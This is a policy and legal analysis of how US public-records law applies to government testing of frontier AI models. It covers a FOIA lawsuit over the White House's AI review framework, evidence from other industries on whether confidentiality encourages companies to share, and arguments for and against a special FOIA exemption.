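The Supreme Court established the basis for reverse-FOIA suits in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler, as a federal contractor, had to give the government reports on the make-up of its workforce, and it sued when a Defense Department agency planned to release some of them. The Court held that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act or under FOIA, because FOIA's exemptions let agencies withhold records but don't require them to. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agencies' decisions, a judge can stop a release that would break another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act.

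The company now has the burden of proof. The judge normally looks only at the file the agency had and asks whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether the judge would have made the same one. The company may therefore never be able to use evidence it left out of its objection.

Suppose someone requests the test results in item (c) a year after the model's launch. If CAISI withholds them and the requester sues, CAISI must persuade a judge that release would still do harm. If CAISI decides to release them and the developer sues, the developer must show that the decision was unlawful or unreasonable. The same pages could stay secret in the first case and be released in the second, so convincing the FOIA officer usually helps a developer more than having a good lawyer afterwards.

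A developer that sues should immediately ask for a temporary order against release, because winning later is useless if the document is already public. It must also point to a law that forbids the release. The confidentiality rule for CRADAs should work as well as the Trade Secrets Act, which is another reason to share data under a CRADA. Danger to the public is not enough by itself, so a developer could not use this kind of suit to block the release of a hazardous transcript with no commercial value unless some statute protected it.

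### Protect Democracy's request

*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* is a requester's suit that illustrates much of this process for records about frontier AI. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sent the same request to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and BIS at the Commerce Department. It asked for the full text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part or considered for it, and the legal authority behind it, and for the same three things about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

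*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026) is a sworn account of the replies. On 17 August, the last day for deciding whether to expedite, ONCD said it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text in the body of an email. BIS and the Treasury had not replied by 1 September.

ONCD's excuse has some merit. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported receiving only 13 requests in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, but it still had 144 overdue after processing 110. However, the main document here was only seven pages long, and the White House had gone over it with companies three days before the request.

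Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, although the 20-working-day deadline at three of the agencies did not expire until 4 September. It could sue those three early over their failure to expedite, which has its own 10-day deadline. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order made before the full case is heard, requiring the agencies to produce the records or an index by 30 September. Protect Democracy admits in its brief that judges seldom grant these in FOIA cases. They have done so when the information would otherwise have arrived too late to be useful, for example after a census or an impeachment trial had ended.

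Several people outside the nonprofit gave evidence about the effects of delay. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said the legislature was about to vote on AI standards without being able to check them against the federal framework. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems, said his firm could price a burdensome rule but not one it could not read. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, a software company that lost access to two Anthropic models in June, when BIS gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive. He said he could not find out whether his competitors were among the roughly 100 organisations reported to have early access to new models.

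This evidence is persuasive about speed, but it does little to show that the records are not exempt. Under the exemptions the government later claimed, the judge does not weigh secrecy against the public's interest in release. If a page is properly classified, the judge has to let the government withhold it, even if a senator badly needs it.

### The answer of 30 October

In a status report that both sides filed on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms given to AI companies joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners who get models early, and the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its broader request for records naming every company that had joined or been considered. Narrowing a request often gets a faster answer, and it makes it harder to justify a refusal by citing the volume of records.

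The answer came on 30 October, 12 weeks after the request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes it as a refusal despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the letter and its Vaughn index covered all four agencies, which had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part.

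| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. For the legal authority behind both programmes, it lists the draft order, which includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Exemption 5 fits this draft fairly well, because officials wrote it before the president signed the final order and it contains legal advice. But it is odd that four agencies running two programmes found only one draft on their legal basis. Protect Democracy can argue that the agencies did not search properly, and the agencies would have to show that their search was reasonable.

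### Was the framework classified?

The Exemption 1 claim is hard to reconcile with officials' earlier statements. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The June executive order classifies the process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the threshold for review is also secret, but the order does not classify the framework. Protect Democracy relied on this distinction in its complaint, which says that it does not seek classified material and that the benchmarks and thresholds "are not the subject of these requests". The October letter nevertheless says that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

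The official's remark is useful but not conclusive evidence. The official was anonymous and spoke loosely of "things", and a judge will give more weight to a sworn statement from whoever classified the document. The framework could also have contained classified details, such as the threshold, from the start. That would explain why officials removed some lines, but not why they withheld all seven pages.

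Officials may also have classified the framework after the request arrived. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, permits this under stricter conditions than usual. The government must not already have released the information to the public with proper authority. The information must meet the ordinary standard for classification, which includes a harm to national security that officials can describe. Officials must consider each document individually, and the head of the agency, the deputy head or a designated senior official must take part personally or direct the decision. The order also forbids classifying information to hide a breach of the law, avoid embarrassment, or delay the release of information that does not need protection.

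Showing the framework to companies was probably not a release to the public, so it would not by itself rule out classification. But people normally need a security clearance to see classified information. If everyone at the meeting on 4 August had one, the government can easily say so. If some did not, either the framework was unclassified that day or officials mishandled it. The government should have to tell the court who classified the document, at what level and on what date. The phrase "grave damage" does not show which level applies, because the 2009 order uses "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret information and "serious damage" for secret.

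Reports of the framework's contents suggest that some parts are more sensitive than others. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks and excludes open models. Protect Democracy's brief, drawing on press reports, adds that the government would hold a model in a high-security environment, log access to it and restrict the company's own employees during the 30-day review. Details of that environment could help a thief, but the rule exempting open models could not, and companies need to know about it.

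The other two claims for the framework look weaker. Exemption 5 protects deliberation, but agencies generally cannot use it to withhold a policy they have adopted, and a White House official had called the framework complete. The government may reply that the framework was still under discussion, and Forlini (2026), reporting on the meeting with companies, does describe the version they saw as the current draft. But showing a draft to outside companies makes it harder to call it an internal paper.

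For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, although a policy for reviewing models is not obviously a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. Protect Democracy wanted the records partly so that Congress could judge whether to renew that act.

### The names of the trusted partners

The government has a better case for some of the 28 messages. It says the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies gave ONCD for national-security purposes. Courts usually treat customer lists as commercial information, and Exemption 4 can still apply when an official repeats the names in an email.

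The word "derived" leaves room for dispute. If officials approved a developer's list without changes, the names are still the developer's information. If they added or removed organisations, those choices are the government's own. Protect Democracy most wants to examine these choices because it suspects that favouritism could affect who gets access. The index would need to separate the developer's list from the officials' changes for the court to judge the claim properly.

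The claim also weakens over time. The earliest message dates from 25 June, around when only selected organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both models were more widely available by the end of July, so if the early messages concern them, most of the harm from releasing the names has probably passed. That may not be true of the September messages.

Even if the names are exempt, the dates, the offices that sent the messages and the number of partners approved each time would show how the programme works without identifying any customer. But the letter says that nothing can be separated from the exempt material. ONCD has told the Justice Department that its response letters confirm it considered foreseeable harm, but this alone would not satisfy the D.C. Circuit.

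According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the White House says parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national-security tests may contain classified information. Protect Democracy replies that it wants the rules, not the tests, and that each new model passes through the review before outsiders can check how it works. The secrecy argument would justify removing passages from the framework, but the government has not yet explained why every line is dangerous.

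Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims when it reported on the letter on 6 November. The judge could accept the government's reasons, demand a more detailed index or order the release of some pages. The judge could also read all 60 pages in private, which would take an afternoon and show whether the framework contains secrets throughout or only in a few places. The AI companies whose customer lists are at stake should be ready to give evidence that they keep those lists private.

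## Judging whether confidentiality makes companies share more

Agencies and companies often defend secrecy by predicting that companies will share less if outsiders can read what they send. The trade associations that wanted a FOIA exemption in 2024 said it would build trust, and the government makes a similar argument in Exemption 4 cases. Several other industries have had special protection for decades, so there is some evidence on whether the prediction is right.

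### When an exemption changes a company's decision

In a simple model, a company that is free to refuse will share a document when:

> benefit of sharing > (chance of release × loss if released) + legal costs

A company that shares technical data might gain expert testing or goodwill with officials. Its legal costs include marking the document, objecting to requests and perhaps going to court. Robert Mayer, who represented broadband companies, told a House panel that the decision to share comes down to whether the benefits at least equal the costs, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Reps Say DHS Can Improve Quality, Timeliness Of Cyber Threat Information*.

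A new exemption lowers the chance of release and perhaps the legal costs. It changes a company's decision only if the benefit of sharing is too small to justify sharing under existing law but large enough to justify it under the exemption.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to give CAISI the technical description of its safeguards, item (b) in the sample submission. The numbers in this example are invented. The developer would lose $20 million if the description became public. Under Exemption 4, it expects a 5% chance of release and $200,000 in legal costs, so the expected cost of sharing is $1.2 million. A special exemption would cut the chance of release to 1% and the legal costs to $100,000, reducing the expected cost to $300,000.

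| Benefit of sharing | Exemption 4 only (cost $1.2 million) | Special exemption (cost $300,000) | Does the exemption matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | Shares | Shares | No |
| $800,000 | Refuses | Shares | Yes |
| $100,000 | Refuses | Refuses | No |

In the middle row, the developer would also share under existing law if it thought the chance of release was below 3%. A good confidentiality agreement or a few favourable court rulings might therefore do as much as a new statute.

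An exemption also doesn't remove other risks. If the developer sees a further 4% chance that hackers will steal the description from a government computer, the expected cost rises by $800,000 in both columns. The developer in the middle row then refuses with or without the exemption, so the exemption no longer changes the decision in any of the three cases.

Companies rarely make this calculation precisely, and they act on the chance of release they believe in, which may be well above the true one. They can also decide passage by passage, sharing a general description of a filter but withholding details of its unfixed gaps. The model predicts what a company will do but doesn't show whether the company's reasons are good, because the expected loss may include embarrassment and lawsuits. Extra sharing improves safety only if someone uses the information.

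### Nuclear operators

The dispute behind *Critical Mass*, the 1992 ruling that made it easier for agencies to withhold information given to them voluntarily, began with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Afterwards, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety through peer review. Its staff studied equipment failures and operators' mistakes, asked plant workers for comments, and sent members reports on what they learned. From 1982 INPO also sent these reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which agreed not to pass them on without INPO's consent.

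Critical Mass Energy Project requested reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1984. In a letter refusing a request for INPO reports, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission predicted that any release would impair the government's ability to get necessary information from INPO in the future.

The evidence for that prediction was thin. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1991), INPO said only that it would stop volunteering the reports to the NRC, not that it would stop writing them or sending them to its members. The NRC conceded that it had the legal power to demand them. In 1987 the court had therefore asked for proof on the narrower question of whether the reports would become less useful if the NRC had to get them some other way.

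Four years later the court still had no adequate answer. The Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991) explains that the court also rejected the argument that release would damage relations between INPO and the NRC, because accepting it would let INPO "dictate" which documents were confidential. The full court then changed the legal test, and the NRC won under a rule that did not require proof that release would make it harder for the agency to gather information. The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) notes that the reports might not have passed the older test. The best-known case about protecting cooperation therefore never settled whether release would have reduced cooperation.

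INPO clearly did not need certainty that its reports would stay confidential. It started sharing them before any court had ruled on them, and it was still sharing them in 1991, although the NRC had lost on appeal in 1987. But the NRC had promised confidentiality and kept fighting to protect the reports, so nobody found out what INPO would have done if they had been released. The accident had also given the industry a strong reason to cooperate, and a presidential commission had urged it to enforce its own standards.

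Power companies received INPO's warnings about faults at other plants, but the regulator, the NRC, made little use of INPO's evaluations of individual plants. GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined these evaluations in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). NRC inspectors had to read them but could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. NRC staff could not name one occasion when they had used an evaluation in their oversight.

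Confidential sharing also left the public with less information. The NRC published about 90 safety notices a year, but over two years it dropped about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One would have described badly set relief valves at three plants, a fault that could make it harder to shut a reactor down safely. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had covered the same problem.

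### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details from them. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

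NASA was already receiving tens of thousands of aviation safety reports a year when Congress passed a specific secrecy law in 1996. That law bars the FAA from releasing voluntarily submitted safety information if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage people from submitting it and that secrecy is consistent with the agency's safety duties. In 2012 Congress added protection for information from several airline programmes, including those that collect employees' reports and flight-recorder data.

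The 1996 law therefore cannot have caused the early growth in reporting. A different kind of confidentiality probably contributed a lot, since pilots trusted NASA to hide their names. But pilots also gained protection from penalties at the same time, so no one can tell from the record how much each change contributed.

NASA uses the reports it receives to alert those who can fix hazards, and publishes them without names in a searchable database. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, although better cockpit warning systems and training also helped. The scheme hides who made a mistake while letting other pilots learn from it. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, because only a few companies build frontier models and a technical account might identify the developer even without its name.

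### Critical infrastructure

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is the closest thing to a test of a special FOIA exemption for companies. It exempted security information about such things as dams, banks and power stations from release under FOIA. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began accepting submissions in February 2004.

The DHS programme had received 289 submissions by January 2006 and had accepted 266 of them for protection, according to GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006). That is a modest number for a programme covering many of the country's largest industries. The figure is also not enough to tell whether companies shared more than before, because the programme was new and they may already have given officials some of the same information informally. Any increase could also have had other causes, since DHS was new and the attacks of September 2001 had made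 security a much higher priority.

The protection led to more sharing in at least two cases. In one case, infrastructure owners supplied information for an investigation of a cyber incident, which DHS officials said they would not have done without the Act. In another, a state refused to share information with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) until the Act could protect it. FEMA then used the information to develop advice on dam security, which it presented at a workshop.

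However, DHS had not issued any public warnings based on the submissions. The National Security Agency used some of the information to research a cyber incident, but the information did not change the agency's conclusions. DHS's own intelligence analysts did not find the submissions essential, because the submissions described weaknesses and the analysts were mostly looking for immediate threats.

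GAO found several reasons why companies withheld information. DHS had not told them what it needed or what it would do with the information. Companies could not control which officials received it, and they feared that regulators would use it against them. No court had upheld the exemption, so some still doubted that it would work. Later GAO testimony listed fear of release and lack of trust in DHS as recurring barriers.

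In the decision model, these companies saw little benefit and did not believe that the chance of release had fallen far. A new exemption for AI could have the same problem at first. Companies also had to send information directly to DHS to get the protection, although some industry groups wanted to send it to agencies they already knew. AI developers already work with CAISI and might not welcome having to send information to another agency to protect it.

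### Cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also protects shared information from FOIA, has a longer record. In 2016, DHS launched a free service that lets computers automatically exchange technical warning signs of attacks. The figures in the table come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the DHS inspector general.

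| Year | Participants outside the federal government | Threat indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation rose from 74 organisations outside the federal government in 2016 to 252 in 2020. The Act may have helped, but the service was also new. Participation then fell by about two-thirds while the Act was still in force, so the lack of a legal exemption cannot explain the fall.

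DHS OIG partly blames poor outreach to potential participants. Industry representatives complained to the House panel that the information was slow to arrive and lacked context. An earlier review by DHS OIG (2022) also found limited progress in improving the information's quality.

The number of items shared is an even worse measure of companies' willingness to cooperate. It collapsed in 2022 mainly because one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million items, left the service. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from a single cybersecurity platform, which accounted for 89% of the collection open to all participants.

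Some evidence suggests that the information was useful. DHS OIG (2017) found that DHS and some other agencies had used it to reduce potential threats. For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and they described the service as useful. Satisfied users may have been more likely to reply, so these answers are weak evidence about the other participants.

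The Act's six-week lapse in October and November 2025 could provide a better test. DHS could compare what the same companies reported before, during and after it. A drop during the lapse would suggest that legal protection matters, but it would not show that protection from FOIA was the reason, because the Act also shields companies from some lawsuits.

### Medical errors

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the error reports that US hospitals send to specialist patient safety organisations, which analyse them and suggest improvements. The reports are confidential, and people suing a hospital generally cannot obtain them. Patients' original medical records do not get this protection.

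More than half of acute-care hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and nearly all of those hospitals valued the relationship, according to a 2019 review described in HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general. Some studies have found that individual organisations helped their members improve.

Much less of this information reached the national database that was meant to let all hospitals learn from it. Between 3 and 13 of the organisations contributed data each year from 2010 to 2022, although 108 were on the government's list in 2023. One reason was the required data format. HHS OIG's 2019 review found that 31 of 74 organisations could not contribute because they did not use it.

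HHS OIG reports that some hospitals were also reluctant to share their data nationally because they doubted that the legal protections would prevent disclosure. These doubts remained 20 years after Congress passed the Act, which suggests that a confidentiality law must be clear as well as strong to persuade cautious lawyers.

The rate of harm to patients changed little. The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalised patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, were harmed by their care in 2008, and 25% were in 2018. These figures show no clear sign that the Act had a large national effect, though harm might have increased without it.

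Hospitals also do not always act on what they know. In a study of the 2018 cases, the inspector general found that hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 recorded harmful events for which it had enough information, and that 11 of those investigations led to improvements, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

### What AI developers have done

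All five major American laboratories signed testing agreements with CAISI without a FOIA exemption written for AI, and developers have often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. They evidently did not need such an exemption to cooperate on this scale.

The companies did have some protection, however, from Exemption 4 and presumably from the terms of their agreements. They also had other reasons to take part. NIST presents the agreements as a way to help companies improve their products, and the events of June and July 2026 showed how much trouble the government could cause a developer. In the decision model, these companies most resemble the one in the top row, which shares with or without a special exemption.

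The number of agreements does not show how much each company held back. A developer could let CAISI query a model and still refuse to explain how its safeguards work. All five companies are also large enough to pay for good lawyers. Legal costs burden smaller developers more, so an exemption might matter more to a small developer that has never signed an agreement.

Government secrecy may also discourage companies from sharing. In August 2026, after officials decided not to publish the framework for the federal review, Semafor reported industry concerns that companies the government had not briefed might not volunteer because they knew too little about it. These concerns were predictions, and Semafor did not identify any company that had refused.

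The worry is still reasonable, because a developer that does not know who will receive its files or what rules will bind them cannot estimate how likely a release is or how much harm it would do. DHS had similar trouble in 2006, when companies did not know how it would use their information. Publishing the existing confidentiality terms might encourage more companies to join and would not require a new law.

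Before Congress grants an exemption, it could ask CAISI which documents developers have refused to provide and what reasons they gave. It should also ask whether a CRADA would have changed their minds. CAISI could answer by type of document, without naming companies. If it could point to several important refusals caused by fear of FOIA, the case for an exemption would be much stronger. If it could not name any, an exemption would probably protect mostly information the government already gets.

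### When the law requires a report

A legal duty to report gives developers a reason to share information even without confidentiality, because they can be penalized for refusing. For example, a developer that would face a large fine for hiding a critical safety incident will usually report it even if it expects the public to read the report.

Companies still choose how much to explain. A company reporting an incident might say only that a control failed and that it has fixed the problem, or it might add that engineers had warned about the control for months. The second version is more useful to a regulator but riskier for the company. INPO officials told GAO that publicity would make power companies defensive and less open, and would lead them to aim for the legal minimum instead of a higher standard.

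Rules can limit this problem but probably cannot remove it. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposed federal law, an independent auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, but not whether its transparency report was complete.

Compulsory reporting can also fail for reasons that have little to do with publicity. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) traced 94 harmful events that hospitals had recorded in October 2018. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to outside bodies, but the hospitals reported only 5. The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths.

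Fifteen cases are too few to give a precise national rate, but they show two problems that a promise of secrecy would not have solved. Some hospitals wrongly believed that an event did not meet the reporting criteria, and others could not tell whether they had reported it. AI developers could make the same mistakes, since the definition of a critical safety incident varies between laws. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

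Confidentiality is therefore most likely to affect the part of a report that the law cannot easily specify. Nuclear plants had to report significant events to the NRC, and those reports were public, but INPO's analysis of what had gone wrong stayed confidential. A similar division could work for item (d), the incident report in the sample submission. The developer would have to state what happened, when, who was affected and whether it had fixed the problem. It could also volunteer its engineers' account of the causes, which might be less frank if they feared its release.

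## Weighing a special exemption against public access

Developers already share a good deal of information with CAISI without a FOIA exemption written for AI, so encouraging more sharing is a weak reason to create one. Congress might have other reasons, such as making the law clearer or withholding dangerous information that the government's own testers discover. But with an exemption, people outside government would lose one of their few ways to check what developers and officials are doing.

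### Company data and government rules

Much of the recent argument about AI secrecy concerns the government's rules rather than companies' data. The White House has refused to publish its framework for the federal review, and critics on the right and the left have objected. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark officials use to test models, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation called such decisions "textbook public records" and filed his own FOIA request. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, called the refusal disappointing.

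On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates at Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions but wanted to see the framework's standards, structure and operational details. Five Democratic senators had already asked for an unclassified account of how officials limit access to models, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The senators warned that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models.

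Defenders of the secrecy told Mitchell that it protects national security and that the framework is still evolving. National security can justify removing particular lines. But the possibility that the rules may change is a poor reason to hide them, because companies have to plan their releases under whichever version is in force. As The Next Web points out, companies that know the terms of a review can build for them, while others have to guess. Secrecy therefore helps the large developers that officials have briefed.

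Nobody could copy a product from these rules, so the commercial reasons for protecting a developer's files do not apply to them. An exemption for developers' data should not cover the rules. It is harder to decide what to do about the data and what government testers learn from the data.

### Would a new law bring certainty?

The most practical argument for an exemption is that courts still disagree about whether a company always needs a promise of confidentiality and what kind of harm an agency must foresee. A short Exemption 3 statute could answer both questions for a developer that is deciding whether to hand over a description of its safeguards and cannot wait years for the courts.

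But courts would have to interpret the wording of a new statute. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which limits what the federal product-safety regulator may reveal about companies, has required since 1972 that disclosures be accurate and "fair". Gregg's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019), a report for Public Citizen, found that neither the regulator's rules nor the courts had done much to explain what "fair" means. A better-written AI statute might avoid this problem, but developers would probably have to wait for the first few rulings before relying on it.

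An exemption that provides certainty can also withhold too much from the public. On 25 June 2026 the Defense Department proposed an exemption to give "more uniform protection" to its "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive records that are not classified. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, replied that the label also covers reports on the safety of military housing and reviews of contractors' performance. The groups argued that the department could classify anything that truly endangered national defence (Freedom of the Press Foundation, *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department's proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information*, 2026).

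They also objected that the defence secretary would decide whether the harm of a release outweighed the public interest in it. An AI exemption with the same design would leave that judgement to an agency that may itself have something to hide. Requesters would nearly always lose, which is the main reason developers would find the exemption predictable.

### Dangerous findings that no company supplied

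The argument about government-made findings is harder to answer. Suppose CAISI's staff write a prompt that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models. Neither Exemption 4 nor a CRADA reliably protects that prompt from release, and classifying it could keep it from the engineers who have to block it.

Opponents of a special exemption are right that nobody has documented a case in which FOIA forced an agency to release a working attack on an AI model. They are also right that the danger is limited to a few kinds of content and so does not justify withholding whole reports. But an agency cannot take back a prompt once it has released it, and Congress need not wait for a harmful release before acting. Working attack methods and hazardous instructions are therefore the best candidates for new protection. Protecting them would leave most of the evaluator's report, item (f) in the sample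 submission, open to requests.

### Harmless records that become dangerous together

A security official might worry that records that look safe individually could reveal a weakness when combined. Suppose CAISI releases a list of the languages in which it tested a model's safeguards. A second record gives the test dates, and a third shows when the developer last changed its filter. An attacker who reads all three may learn that nobody has tested the current filter in Portuguese. AI models make such comparisons easy because they can search thousands of pages for details that fit together.

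There is a real risk that someone could combine released facts to work out protected ones, and it applies to some of the general information about topics and methods that an agency ought to release. But almost any fact could be useful in this way, so an agency could cite the risk to withhold everything.

Existing law deals with part of the problem. The 2009 order on classified information lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something damaging to national security that they do not reveal separately. Under Exemption 4, the judge in the Tesla case *Greenspan* accepted that a competitor could learn more by combining records. In both situations the agency has to explain what the combination would reveal. The same requirement would be sensible for AI. CAISI could withhold the date of the filter change if it explained which released records made the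 date dangerous.

### Small agencies and technical records

CAISI has few people to spare for reviewing documents. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British body at almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. A FOIA officer cannot tell which lines of a transcript would help an attacker, so a tester has to stop testing and explain. A flat exemption would save that time and reduce the risk that a tired reviewer misses a sensitive line.

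Even with a special exemption, officials would have to check whether each record fell within it. If the difficulty is a shortage of reviewers, Congress could pay for more, and developers can help by marking sensitive passages and explaining why they marked them.

Special secrecy rules can create work. Section 6(b) requires the product-safety regulator to warn companies before releasing information that identifies them, and the regulator sent 6,639 such warnings in 2014. Gregg explains that if someone requests a document naming 20 companies, the regulator prepares 20 versions, each hiding the names of the other 19. A simple ban on release would involve less paperwork, but any exemption limited to dangerous data will need experts to tell dangerous data from harmless data.

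### When CAISI stopped publishing

The strongest argument against a broad exemption is that outsiders could not check the government's tests. They already have much less to check than they did in early 2026. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the executive order on frontier models. This account comes from unnamed people in a *Wall Street Journal* story, which Hindustan Times carried in full as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models and sharing results within the government.

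The White House did not confirm the order to the newspaper. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that the administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross's work. The supposed reason for the halt was that the framework was unfinished, but it was complete by August, and AP found in November that the centre was still not publishing its research.

The halt seems to have gone well beyond protecting companies' secrets. CAISI had earlier published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. Those reports presumably contained no confidential data from an American company. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd (2026) accepted the administration's security concerns and asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent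 possible".

OpenAI also lobbied for CAISI, but the *Journal* reports that it wanted to preserve the centre's power, which does not necessarily mean it wanted the centre to publish. Some people told AP that working more closely with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money. That may be true, but if the centre publishes nothing, the public will still depend on what companies say about their own models.

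Keeping test results secret could plausibly stop foreign spies from learning which unannounced model is worth stealing, but this argument is much less convincing once a developer is selling the model and advertising its abilities. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The companies chose what to include, so these documents are no substitute for an independent report, but they do show that a developer can publish some of a government tester's findings.

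Outsiders also need to see more than a score. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that the public cannot judge whether the government's benchmarks are any good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave AP the example of an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake on the way, which would still get full marks on a test of the booking alone. A researcher has to see the steps the agent took to find that error, so an agency should release at least some transcripts.

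Officials stopped the reports without a new exemption, because FOIA does not generally require an agency to publish research that no one has requested. Anyone can still request the unpublished evaluations, and CAISI would have to justify each passage it withheld. A blanket exemption for evaluation records would remove this remaining way to obtain them.

### What existing law already protects

Opponents of an exemption argue that FOIA already protects real trade secrets. This is correct for most of a developer's files, especially since *Argus Leader* made business information easier to protect. Deepa Varadarajan, a law professor who studies trade secrecy, criticised the effect of that ruling in *Business Secrecy Expansion and FOIA* (2021). Critics like her think the law already gives business too much secrecy, and another exemption would add to it.

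AI companies can also claim a great deal as secret. Ordinary trade secret law defines trade secrets more broadly than FOIA does. According to Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, it covers system prompts, research ideas and even the knowledge of what does not work. His example is a new safety test that a competitor could copy after learning its basic idea. A company could redact the whole procedure in good faith, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was sound.

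Exemption 4 protects commercial information and was not designed to prevent attacks, so it may not cover dangerous text that has no commercial value. This is the best argument for a special exemption, but it supports exempting only hazardous content, not everything a developer submits.

Like a CRADA, a blanket exemption would also remove the foreseeable-harm rule, but for every developer's evaluation data. CAISI could refuse to release even old test scores without identifying any harm, and a requester could dispute only whether the scores were evaluation data.

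Supporters might reply that officials are bad at predicting what an attacker will find useful, and that one wrong guess could be disastrous. That is a fair reason to drop the harm test for working attacks, where the harm is obvious, but not for old scores. Congress could write a separate test for records that fall in between.

### Checking for favouritism

Secrecy makes it hard to know whether officials treat developers equally. According to Axios, the government has not published its criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get powerful models early, and it is unclear whether foreign governments can qualify.

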